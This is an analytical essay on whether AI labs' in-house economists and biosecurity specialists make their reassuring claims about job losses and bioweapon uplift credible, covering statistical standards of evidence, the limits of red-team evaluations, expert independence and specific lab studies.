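# In-house domain experts at AI labs as a check on reassuring risk claims

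## What must a lab show before its claim that a risk is small can be believed?

AI labs are companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also publish statements about how their products affect people, including whether AI costs workers their jobs, helps someone make a biological weapon, or damages its users' mental health. Machine learning offers few methods for answering such questions, so labs have hired economists, biosecurity specialists, social scientists and clinicians. They have also partnered with national laboratories, the government research centres that hold much of a state's knowledge about weapons. Whether this makes the labs' statements more believable depends on what a believable statement requires.

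A reassuring risk claim is a lab's statement that a harm from its technology is absent, small, unlikely or under control. For example, a lab might say that few jobs are in danger because its customers mostly use AI to help with their work and seldom to replace it. The evidence would be usage data, the lab's records of what people do with its models, which labs usually publish only in aggregate. A lab might also say that its model gives a novice no significant help with biological weapons beyond what a search engine offers. That claim could rest on an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. The claim would normally appear in a system card, the report in which a lab describes a new model's safety tests and its own conclusions from them. Or a lab might say that only a tiny share of conversations show signs of a mental health crisis.

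An engineer who trained a model can measure what it writes, but these risk claims concern what happens when people use it. Showing that AI has eliminated few jobs requires estimating how many jobs there would have been without it, which is hard even with good data. Showing that a novice could not follow a model's instructions at the laboratory bench requires knowing where novices go wrong, often at steps that no written protocol mentions. A clinician knows that lonely or distressed people seek company, so heavy chatbot use and poor mental health can occur together whichever one causes the other.

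The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary set of commitments for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The European Commission accepts adherence to it as a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Labs that sign the code promise that their evaluation teams will combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The code suggests evidence such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. An in-house expert, meaning a lab employee who specializes in a field other than machine learning (including academics on leave), can supply knowledge of the risk.

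### Seven tests

Disciplinary standards are what a field normally requires before it accepts a finding. As late as 2024, Paskov, Berglund and Smith wrote that no standards yet existed to promote the quality or legitimacy of general-purpose AI evaluations. Standards in older fields differ in the details, but economists, microbiologists and psychiatrists would all put a claim through roughly the same tests.

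1. State the question and the threshold in advance. A lab that decides after seeing the results how much harm would have been too much can always draw the line just above what it found. Medical researchers who want to show that two treatments do equally well have to specify and justify beforehand the largest difference they would accept, as *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* explains. In AI the line is often vague. The review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a company framework that sets its limit for weapons risk at "material uplift" and gives no figure for "material".

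2. Make a suitable comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes uplift as a change in human performance attributable to AI access, and nobody can attribute a change without knowing how people do otherwise. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, ask for three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system alone, and people working with the AI. Without the AI-alone condition, researchers cannot tell whether the participants contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

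3. Use a sample large enough to detect the harm. Statisticians call a study's chance of detecting an effect of a given size its power. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power for the smallest effect that would worry anyone, because in safety work a missed danger costs more than a false alarm. They judged the labs' published uplift studies too small and too inconsistent to compare.

4. Open the methods and data. Other researchers need enough detail to find mistakes. Weapons research makes this difficult, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) evaluators of chemical and biological risks report their results in varying detail or withhold them entirely.

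5. Disclose interests. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or ideological stake that could affect a researcher's judgement. Readers need to know about it partly because of the funding effect, the tendency of industry-funded studies to reach conclusions that favour the sponsor more than other studies do.

6. Submit to outside criticism. The usual form is external peer review, in which specialists who neither wrote the study nor work for its sponsor criticise it, normally before a journal accepts it.

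7. Let others replicate the result. One study can mislead in either direction. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, recall 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five showed a statistically significant benefit, yet all 24 together showed a 22% fall in deaths, and doctors were slow to recognise the value of the treatment because most single trials looked like failures.

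A study that fails any of the first three tests probably cannot show whether the harm is small, however candid its authors are. The other four tests let people outside the lab check whether the study failed any of those three.

### Why a failed search for harm may not be enough

To support a claim that a risk is low, a lab must show an upper bound, which is the largest harm consistent with its data. This is necessary because uneventful cases can't rule out a harm, even though one clear case can prove that it exists. The study supports the claim, under the conditions it tested, if the upper bound is below the threshold for low risk, and is inconclusive if the bound is above it.

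Take an invented uplift study. Fifty people try a laboratory task with ordinary tools, and five succeed. Another fifty try it with an AI model, and again five succeed. The difference is zero, and the lab could truthfully write that it found no significant uplift. But five successes in fifty attempts give only a rough estimate of a 10% success rate. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

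√(0.1 × 0.9 / 50 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 50) = 0.06,

or 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, extends 1.96 times as far in each direction, which makes it about plus or minus 12 points. AI help might have raised the success rate from 10% to 22%. A doubling, to 20%, falls inside the interval, and the study has not excluded it. (The formula is crude for counts this small; a better one widens the interval slightly.)

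If AI had really doubled the success rate, a study of this size would have found a significant difference only about three times in ten. To have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling when AI makes no difference, the lab would need about 190 people in each group. Ruling out a rise from 10% to 12% with the same probability would require about 4,700 in each.

Whether a result is reassuring depends as much on the threshold for concern as on the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect of concern, and by that threshold the invented study is reassuring, because 22% is far below 50%. Whether a doubling would be tolerable depends on the task. It would hardly matter for brewing beer but could matter a great deal for a step towards a pandemic virus. Judging what a doubling would mean therefore takes a biologist, even if a statistician can compute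 the interval.

Statisticians can test a claim that an effect is small with an equivalence test, in which they assume that the effect is large enough to matter and call it negligible only if the data contradict that assumption. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, describes this test and several alternatives to biologists, and points out that a conventional significance test can provide evidence only against the hypothesis of no effect, never for it. Even people who know their subjects well sometimes treat a failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a survey by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical reports, published between 1992 and 1996, that investigated or claimed the equivalence of two treatments. In 67% of them, the researchers had claimed equivalence after an ordinary test failed to find a difference. Altman and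 Bland describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients although a calculation had called for 1,800. The researchers declared the treatments equally effective, even though their confidence interval included a difference of 20 percentage points. These researchers were working in their own field, so hiring a specialist does not by itself protect a lab from the same error.

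Regulators can ask companies for an upper bound on a risk. In *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), its guidance on new treatments for type 2 diabetes, the US drug regulator, the FDA, addressed the concern that such drugs might cause heart attacks and strokes. It asked companies to compare the rate of these events in patients on the new drug with the rate in a control group. Before applying for approval, a company was to show that the upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run a further trial after approval to bring it below 1.3. The FDA added that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8. In 2020 the FDA proposed replacing this guidance. The new draft no longer asked every company to rule out the same fixed level of risk, according to RAPS, a society for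 regulatory professionals. The draft still set a minimum amount of evidence, including 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug in late-stage trials.

Rare harms are harder to rule out. Suppose a lab examines n cases and finds no harm. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). By the same rule, if a lab reviews 1,000 randomly chosen chatbot users and finds nobody harmed, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, which would be 300,000 people in a service with 100 million users.

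Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke a model into harmful answers, and the result is clean if they get none. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts is almost as likely with either model, so someone who began with even odds that the model was dangerous should still think there is about a 44% chance that it is. If the rates were one in 100 and one in 200, the same result would lower that chance to about 7%. Clean results can therefore be strong evidence about common harms, but they provide almost no evidence about very rare ones. With 100,000 prompts and a harm rate below about 14 per million, a clean result cannot even halve the odds that the model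 is dangerous. The calculation assumes that the prompts are approximately independent trials, which may not be true of real test sets.

Making a test better at distinguishing dangerous models from acceptable ones helps more than adding prompts. In an illustration with invented rates, Kaur supposes a procedure that draws out the harm nine times in ten if the model is dangerous and one time in ten if it is acceptable. If that procedure fails to draw out the harm once, the result is as strong evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that draw out no harm. This is a good argument for hiring specialists, since a virologist is more likely than an engineer to know which questions would reveal the difference.

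The virologist still needs an engineer to find out how much the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from computer security. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws on one benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools and procedures, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. A security expert who trusted the first figure would have badly underestimated the model. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower limit on what a model can do, but never an upper one, though they allow that testers who outdo every likely attacker could in principle assess the risk of human misuse. Kaur's more generous calculation does not really contradict them, because it bounds the rate of harm under a particular testing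 procedure, and somebody outside the lab may find a better one.

Some researchers doubt that these statistical demands suit the subject. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies of people doing physical laboratory work will mostly be too small to have much statistical power, and that investigators should combine the numbers with close observation of what participants did. This is sensible advice for learning how a model helps or for catching a danger early, but it gives much less support to a claim of low risk. Watching ten people fail may explain why they failed, but it doesn't lower the upper bound on the risk. A lab with only that kind of evidence should say that the risk remains uncertain.

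### Competence, independence and control of publication

Even if a lab has hired a good economist or virologist and the study is sound, a reader outside the lab still needs to know whether the expert could have reached an unwelcome conclusion and whether anyone would have heard about it. The first depends on the expert's independence and the second on who controls publication, so competence, the ability to judge the question, is not enough. Independence is freedom from the organisation whose product is being examined. The EU's *Code of Practice* defines an independent external party as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the lab and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. Publication control is the power to decide whether, when and in what wording a finding becomes public.

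Hiring a specialist gives a lab competence, but the lab must also show that the specialist is independent and free to speak, for instance through a written right to publish unfavourable results or a record of having published some. Third-party assessment, in which an outside organisation tests a model or checks a safety claim, improves independence. However, an outside assessor who knows little biology may run the wrong test, and a confidentiality agreement can prevent a competent, independent assessor from speaking. Under the *Code of Practice*, outside evaluators who need commercially confidential information must agree to protect it. If a summary of the lab's own risk report is needed, the lab publishes one with removals for security and commercial reasons.

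The table gives the usual arrangements. Individual contracts differ.

| | Who pays | Who chooses the question | Who sees the data | Who approves publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house expert | The lab | The expert and the lab's managers | The expert, often including private user records and unreleased models | The lab |
| Partner institution, such as a national laboratory | The state, the lab or both | Both, by agreement | The partner, as far as the agreement allows | Usually both; the state may keep results secret |
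| Peer reviewer | Usually nobody | The study's authors | The reviewer, as far as the authors supply it | A journal's editor, once the lab has let the authors submit |
| Third-party assessor | The lab, a charity or a government | The assessor, the lab or both | The assessor, as far as the lab grants access | The assessor, the lab or both, depending on the contract |

The lab has some control over every row of the table. For example, even demanding journal reviewers never see a study that the lab decided not to submit.

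### What an in-house expert can do that outsiders cannot

There is still a good case for checking risk claims inside a lab, because much of the relevant evidence exists nowhere else. Private conversations with a chatbot may be the best available record of how distressed people use it, and a lab has sound reasons not to share them with outsiders. Staff can also work with versions of a model that have few or no safeguards, which show more clearly what it can do. Signatories of the *Code of Practice* promise outside evaluators such access where appropriate, but employees do not have to negotiate for it.

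Speed also matters because, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, large studies with human participants can take months while models advance from week to week. An outside team that starts when a model is nearly finished may report on a model the lab has already replaced. The *Code of Practice* describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but an in-house expert can begin long before that period starts.

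A full account of how a model helped someone past a difficult step in making a pathogen would be useful to an attacker, so publishing everything would be reckless. A small group with security training can study the details and keep them contained. Outside bodies can do this too, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that state evaluators are uniquely able to bring national-security information into their tests. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that such institutes keep secure registers where labs would file their study plans for independent review before collecting data. This would preserve some outside criticism without public disclosure.

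An employee can also get the product changed. A clinician at the lab who notices that a chatbot encourages a user's delusions can ask for different training before release, whereas a journal article on the same problem might appear a year later. An early fix may help users more than a well-designed study.

Medicine has long relied on research by interested parties, and drug companies run many of the trials of their own drugs. The FDA's 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs let companies keep running the studies, but it asked for an independent committee to decide which events counted as heart attacks or strokes, without knowing which patients had received the drug. It also asked companies to hand over the data sets so that others could verify the findings.

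## Have in-house economists made claims about jobs more rigorous?

AI labs have hired economists with strong academic reputations to study how AI affects work. OpenAI (2024) made Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, a Duke University professor and former chief economist of the US Department of Commerce, its first chief economist. OpenAI asked him to lead research on how AI would affect growth, job creation and the labour market, and said the work would also help it serve its developers and business customers. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, told a Harvard audience in September 2026 that he wanted to help the company see the trade-offs between public benefit and commercial interest in its decisions, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

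Three more professors joined AI labs in the months after May 2026. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reports that Anthropic hired Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Chad Jones of Stanford, that Google hired Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, and that all three are on leave from their universities. Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that would match or beat humans at most intellectual tasks. Anthropic had earlier listed Korinek as an outside member of its Economic Advisory Council. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time, left the company in May.

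Much of what these teams publish starts from usage data, which only the labs have.

### What the labs learn from conversations

Anthropic's economists publish the Anthropic Economic Index. They match a sample of anonymised conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, to tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in about 800 occupations. They also sort the conversations into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together. The January 2026 edition drew on 2 million conversations. Axios concluded from it, in *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs rather than putting them out of work.

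The split between automation and augmentation depends on which customers the economists look at. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites index data in which about half of the use of Claude's chat application looked like automation. The share was about three quarters among customers who connect Claude to their own software through its API.

In 2025 OpenAI published a study of how people use ChatGPT, which found that 20–25% of messages involved seeking information, according to Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, an article from The Economist. Chatterji has made broader claims in public. At the European Central Bank's forum in June 2026, he said that the feared mass job losses had not happened and that software development jobs had not declined as many people had predicted, according to 杨's *AI会带来失业？*. He also told Barron's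 that AI was much more likely to complement workers than to replace them, and pointed out that unemployment had stayed below 5%, as reported in the Greek site Newmoney's *Ρόνι Τσάτερτζι*. Official statistics can support a statement about unemployment so far, but the claim about complementing workers is partly a forecast, and counting what people ask ChatGPT can't test it.

OpenAI's economists were still studying usage in December 2026. In *The demand for frontier intelligence*, they found that weekly requests to the company's most advanced models grew 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November, while all requests grew 1.4-fold. They did not examine how employment at those businesses changed.

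Google's economists drew the boldest conclusion from usage data. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which Imas co-wrote, analysed 14.7 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. It found some AI use in occupations that cover 88% of US employment, but in the median occupation with any use, people used AI for only 21% of the tasks. People tried to hand over a whole task in less than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive work, such as testing a hypothesis or designing something. Iscenko and colleagues wrote that they had found no evidence in their data that AI was about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale. Tiku notes that headlines in major news outlets repeated that AI was helping workers and not replacing them. Axios' *Google* (2026) reported that AI had yet to become the job-automating force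 many workers fear.

The report's details are less reassuring. The figure of under 10% covers only non-routine cognitive work, which makes up almost 65% of the work-related interactions. The rest includes routine work, the kind that computers have historically taken over first. The detailed analysis also excludes paid use of Google's API, including by companies that run Google's models through its cloud service. Anthropic's figures suggest that API customers automate more than people who chat, so the omission probably makes automation look rarer than it is. Iscenko and colleagues disclose these limits and say that their data can reveal little about whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring. Finding no sign of displacement in the data is therefore weak evidence that none is happening.

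They thank David Autor, a leading labour economist at MIT, for reviewing the work. According to Google's *AI & Economy Research Program*, Autor holds a three-year visiting fellowship at the company. He may still have been a severe critic, but because of that tie his review does not count as external peer review.

### Why helpful conversations can accompany job losses

Mishkin pushed to share OpenAI's usage data while she worked there. But when policymakers approached her at a summit in India in February 2026, she explained that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT would give them only part of the information they needed. She told Tiku that usage data cannot show whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker. To learn that, someone has to watch a company redesign its workflow to do without the worker.

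Her argument holds even if a lab classifies every conversation correctly. Suppose that ten people in an office write 100 reports a week, and that each starts using a chatbot that saves a fifth of the time. They discuss every draft with it, so a usage study would record pure augmentation. The same 100 reports now need only eight people. In general, the number of workers L that an employer needs is the output it can sell, Y, divided by the output per worker, A:

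L = Y / A.

The chatbot raises each worker's output from 10 reports to 12.5. If customers still want 100 reports, the office needs eight workers instead of ten. If cheaper reports attract enough new business to raise the total to 125, all ten keep their jobs, and at 150 the office hires two more people. Usage data contain some information about output per worker but none about total output, so the same conversations are compatible with layoffs, no change or new jobs. Automation is just as ambiguous, because a firm can hand a chore entirely to AI and give its staff other work.

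The records also leave out relevant people. An employer who decides to cut a department may never use the chatbot. Workers who lose their jobs stop using it at work and drop out of the sample, and applicants the firm doesn't hire were never in it. If the firm replaces the department with a rival lab's agent, the first lab has no record of it.

At the Harvard event, according to The Harvard Crimson, the economist Jason Furman imagined a model taking over from his research assistant and asked whether that was augmentation or displacement. McCrory said it was both, because Furman would get more done and the assistant would lose the job. A usage study would record Furman's use of the model but not the assistant's job loss. McCrory also told the audience that Claude had not automated all the tasks in any occupation, but that would still be true if an office needed eight people instead of ten.

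The labs' economists know about the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic each sent one to a panel at Stanford in May 2026, alongside economists from LinkedIn and Zillow. According to Technology Policy Institute's *BLS Data, School Phone Bans, and AI's Effects on Labor Markets* (2026), the panellists stressed how difficult it was to translate exposure to AI into effects on employment, because outcomes varied widely between firms and teams, even in software engineering. By late November Anthropic had published a report on how AI was changing employment within the company. Studying an employer directly is closer to what Mishkin recommends, although an AI lab is not a typical workplace.

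### What employment data show

Anthropic's strongest work on jobs uses government statistics as well as its own records. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Massenkoff and McCrory asked whether people in the occupations most exposed to AI had become more likely to be unemployed. They scored each occupation's exposure by the share of working time spent on tasks that a language model could speed up and that people already use Claude for at work. Automated use counted in full and assistance counted half. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, while 30% of workers were in occupations that scored zero.

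Massenkoff and McCrory then used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households, to compare the unemployment rate of the most exposed quarter of workers with that of the unexposed 30%. They checked whether the gap had changed after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a method called difference-in-differences. Unemployment had risen slightly in the exposed group relative to the unexposed group, but they could not distinguish the increase from zero.

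They also roughly estimated the smallest relative rise in unemployment their method would detect, which was about one percentage point. A reassuring risk claim needs an upper bound of this kind, and Google's report gives none for displacement. A rise just below that bound could still do a lot of harm. Unemployment in the exposed group is normally about 3%, so one point is an increase of a third, or 400,000 people if the group contains a quarter of 160 million workers.

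The comparison has weaknesses that an outside economist would look for. As Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge, the method would not detect a rise in unemployment from AI that was equal in both groups. The groups also differ in ways that have little to do with AI. Members of the exposed group earn 47% more on average and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree, and their unemployment rose much less in the pandemic. Any other shock that affects office and restaurant workers differently could create or hide a gap in unemployment between the groups.

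The choice of outcome matters too. Massenkoff and McCrory focused on unemployment because it counts people who want a job and haven't found one. But unemployment figures for programmers can miss a graduate who never gets a first job, because the graduate may have no occupation on record or may give up looking and leave the labour force. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also examined the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. In the exposed occupations, that rate was 14% lower on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. The result was only just statistically significant, and they found no such fall among workers over 25.

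Outside economists had already warned about young workers' jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied records from the payroll processor ADP. The 2025 results that Massenkoff and McCrory cite show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6–16%, mainly because firms were hiring fewer of them. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, names software developers and customer service representatives as notable examples. It also reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points from three years earlier.

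Payroll records have an advantage over a household survey here, because survey respondents can misreport when they changed jobs. Neither source shows why an employer didn't hire someone. The Economist objects that the Stanford explanation requires firms to have started shedding young workers as soon as ChatGPT appeared, when it was nowhere near good enough to replace them. This is a serious objection to blaming AI for any decline that began in 2022, but it has less force against Massenkoff and McCrory's hiring figures, in which the two groups of occupations visibly diverge only in 2024. LinkedIn's economist told the Stanford panel that hiring was down in exposed and insulated occupations alike, which could mean that the whole labour market had weakened. Massenkoff and McCrory add that young people who weren't hired might have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to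 university.

An in-house team and an outside one, using different data, found similar signs of trouble for beginners, but neither has shown that AI is the cause. Anthropic's economists could support the claim that AI had not yet caused a large rise in unemployment among exposed workers. They did not claim that nobody had lost a job because of AI, which they could not have supported.

### Three scenarios without probabilities

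In September 2026 Korinek and other economists at Anthropic published a model of the US economy up to 2030. They divide workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which AI can affect directly, and all others. They then make assumptions about a few quantities and calculate what follows.

The calculation begins with the share of all tasks that AI is able to do, m, and the share of those for which people actually use it, d. The product m × d is the share of the economy's tasks done with AI. Next comes the productivity gain on each such task, a, measured as a logarithm. In a simplified version of the model, total productivity rises by about

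0.6 × m × d × a,

where 0.6 is the share of national income that goes to workers. (A further gain from faster research turns out to be tiny by 2030.) This gives roughly 0.7%, 3% and 14% for the three scenarios, close to the results of the full simulation. GDP rises by about twice as much, because higher returns attract investment in more capital.

How much of the gain reaches workers in exposed jobs also depends on two assumptions, the share of AI use that automates a task outright and the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task automated. In the model, workers who lose cognitive jobs must look for other work, often in a different occupation, and face a penalty for how hard that is. Cognitive wages fall too slowly to keep everyone employed, so some people are laid off and search for months.

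| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those for which people use it (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks done with AI (m × d) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per task (a in brackets) | 35% (0.30) | 57% (0.45) | about 120% (0.80) |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
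| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues write that the scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". The starting points for 2026 come from data, including Massenkoff and McCrory's exposure scores and a Census Bureau survey of firms. The values for 2030 are assumptions, though Korinek and colleagues chose some to span published estimates. The results depend almost entirely on these assumptions. From the modest scenario to the extreme one, m × d × a increases twentyfold, and so does the gain in GDP. The model therefore provides no evidence about whether 18% unemployment among cognitive workers is likely.

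Publishing the assumptions is still useful. Someone who thinks AI will do little harm to employment has to say which number in the table is too high, and can try alternatives in Anthropic's online tool. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about the same quantities, and the median answers implied an economy close to the substantial scenario.

Eighteen outside economists sent detailed comments on a draft, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which introduces the tool. They included Daron Acemoglu, whose own estimate of AI's effect on growth is close to the modest scenario, and Tom Cunningham, who had left OpenAI in 2025, reportedly frustrated by limits on what he could publish. In response to the reviewers' comments, the team allowed AI to raise the returns to capital and allowed wages in exposed and unexposed occupations to diverge. Anthropic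 says it did not ask the reviewers to endorse the conclusions, and it lists objections that remain open. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, and some thought the modest one already understated what the data show. Publishing the objections is good practice and is rare in system cards, but no reviewer could have stopped publication.

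Some of the model's simplifications make the harm look smaller. It leaves out the further job losses that occur in a recession when people who lose their jobs cut their spending. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could threaten the jobs that displaced workers move into. And it assumes that a displaced manager who finds work in another occupation immediately earns the going wage there.

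The scenarios may take time to test. Korinek told reporters, in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two would show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity were growing. In the model, though, almost all the divergence in the economy comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues point out that weak effects on employment in 2026 fit the modest scenario and the early stages of the extreme one equally well, so a lab that cited stable job statistics today as proof that the danger was small would contradict its own economists.

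### Publishing quickly

The Economist was unimpressed by much of the labs' output. It called Anthropic's index a random collection of data about the use of Claude, and mocked a March 2026 report for concluding that people get better at using Claude with experience. It also warned that economists who move to technology companies tend to drift from large social questions towards narrow ones, such as how to design ad auctions. It was harshest about universities, where research on the economics of AI was still scarce three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. By comparison, two months into the Covid-19 pandemic, close to a third of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American outlet for such papers, had been about the pandemic's effects.

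Tiku reports that Chatterji defends fast publication because governments and companies are making their decisions now, and it lets his team's findings reach them in time. Anthropic takes the same approach. In its job advertisement *Transformative AI Research Economist, Economic Research*, it asks for someone who will meet tight deadlines and revise in public as new data arrive. Academic economists also circulate working papers long before a journal accepts them, so speed alone does not make the labs' work substandard. A description of who uses a chatbot loses most of its value if it appears two years late, and an error in it does little damage.

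People may act on a claim that jobs are safe before anyone has checked it. Headlines also spread faster than revisions, and they distort results in both directions. Massenkoff and McCrory found limited evidence of any effect, and mentioned a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" as an example of a shock large enough for their method to detect. The next day, Angelo (2026) called such a recession absolutely possible in the headline of *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*. The National opened its story on the scenarios by warning that more than one in five white-collar workers could be unemployed within four years, but the figure in the extreme scenario is 17.9%, which is less than one in five.

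### Economists expect less change than AI researchers do

In-house economists may make a lab's claims about jobs more reassuring. The Economist describes a survey by Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia and colleagues, which asked people to suppose that AI would rival or surpass the brightest humans by 2030. Even then, the median academic economist expected US GDP to be growing by only 3.5% a year in 2050, compared with 5.3% for AI researchers. At those rates, the economy would double in about 20 and 13 years respectively. In a separate survey by the University of Chicago, only 11% of leading economists agreed that AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next decade.

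Economists have reasons to expect AI to raise incomes slowly. Earlier technologies did so because firms had to find money, reorganise and overcome resistance before they could benefit. In Britain, decades passed between the breakthroughs of the industrial revolution and faster growth. Critics reply that AI may not follow this pattern. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University argues that Acemoglu's forecast is low because it assumes that AI will not do new things.

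AI researchers and economists each know more about different numbers in Korinek and colleagues' model. AI researchers are better placed to judge what AI will be able to do by 2030, while economists know more about how fast firms adopt technology and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. A small predicted effect on employment could rest on good evidence about adoption and a poor guess about capability, so an economist's reassurance is no more reliable than the technical forecast behind it. An economist at a lab can at least ask its engineers, an advantage most academics lack.

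The economists at the labs are not a random sample of their profession. Anthropic advertised for people willing to model scenarios outside the range that economists usually consider, and Tiku notes that Korinek, Jones and Imas had all published work on the potential economic benefits of highly advanced AI. Such people may take the possibility of large job losses more seriously than other economists do, and also the possibility of the large growth that a lab would like to promise.

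### Alarming numbers can also serve a lab

Anthropic's extreme scenario shows that a lab will let its economists publish frightening figures about its own industry. But those figures are not necessarily against the lab's interests, because an investor could read the scenario as a good reason to own shares in an AI company. In it, almost 18% of cognitive workers are out of work, but the US economy is a third larger, and income from capital is 81% higher than it would be without AI, while total income from labour hardly changes.

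Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, used the scenario in this way at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in October 2026. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, he said an internal model suggested US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI spread through the economy in the coming year. He conceded that this sounded far-fetched but said it followed from the technology continuing to improve. The economists' model requires much more, including almost complete automation of the tasks AI takes on and no new cognitive tasks for people. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, Clark said he expects AI to spread more slowly than it improves.

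The scenario also favours a remedy that a lab can accept more easily than limits on what it may sell. If enormous growth arrives along with mass unemployment, the obvious response is for governments to tax the gains and support the people who lose out, and Clark told NPR that policymakers "should get ready to spend". McCrory's team of economists at Anthropic is exploring whether the company could instead steer its technology towards complementing workers, though he said he did not know whether that was possible.

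There are good reasons not to treat the extreme scenario as marketing. A forecast of mass unemployment could provoke regulation and frighten customers. Korinek had also used similar scenarios before he joined Anthropic, so the idea evidently didn't come from the lab. The most radical cases in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which the NBER published, combined a more than tenfold increase in output with collapsing wages.

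Anthropic's alarming scenario about 2030 is weak evidence that its economists could publish an unwelcome finding about the present. The scenario attributes no harm to an existing product, and nobody can yet prove it wrong. Massenkoff and McCrory took a greater risk when they reported that fewer young people were finding work in the occupations where Claude was used most. A harder test would be whether Anthropic's economists could publish a study showing that companies had cut staff after buying Claude.

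## Have in-house biosecurity specialists made claims about weapons risk more rigorous?

Economists can check a lab's claims about jobs against government statistics, but no agency counts the people who try to make a biological weapon and fail for want of help. A lab that calls this risk small has to produce or commission most of the evidence. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described what the company believed was the largest study so far of how AI affects people's access to such information. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.)

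OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The biologists assigned GPT-4 got a research version that answered dangerous questions, while the students got the ordinary one. Everyone answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and nobody did any laboratory work. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, an outside firm, wrote the questions and the marking scheme, and marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

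On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

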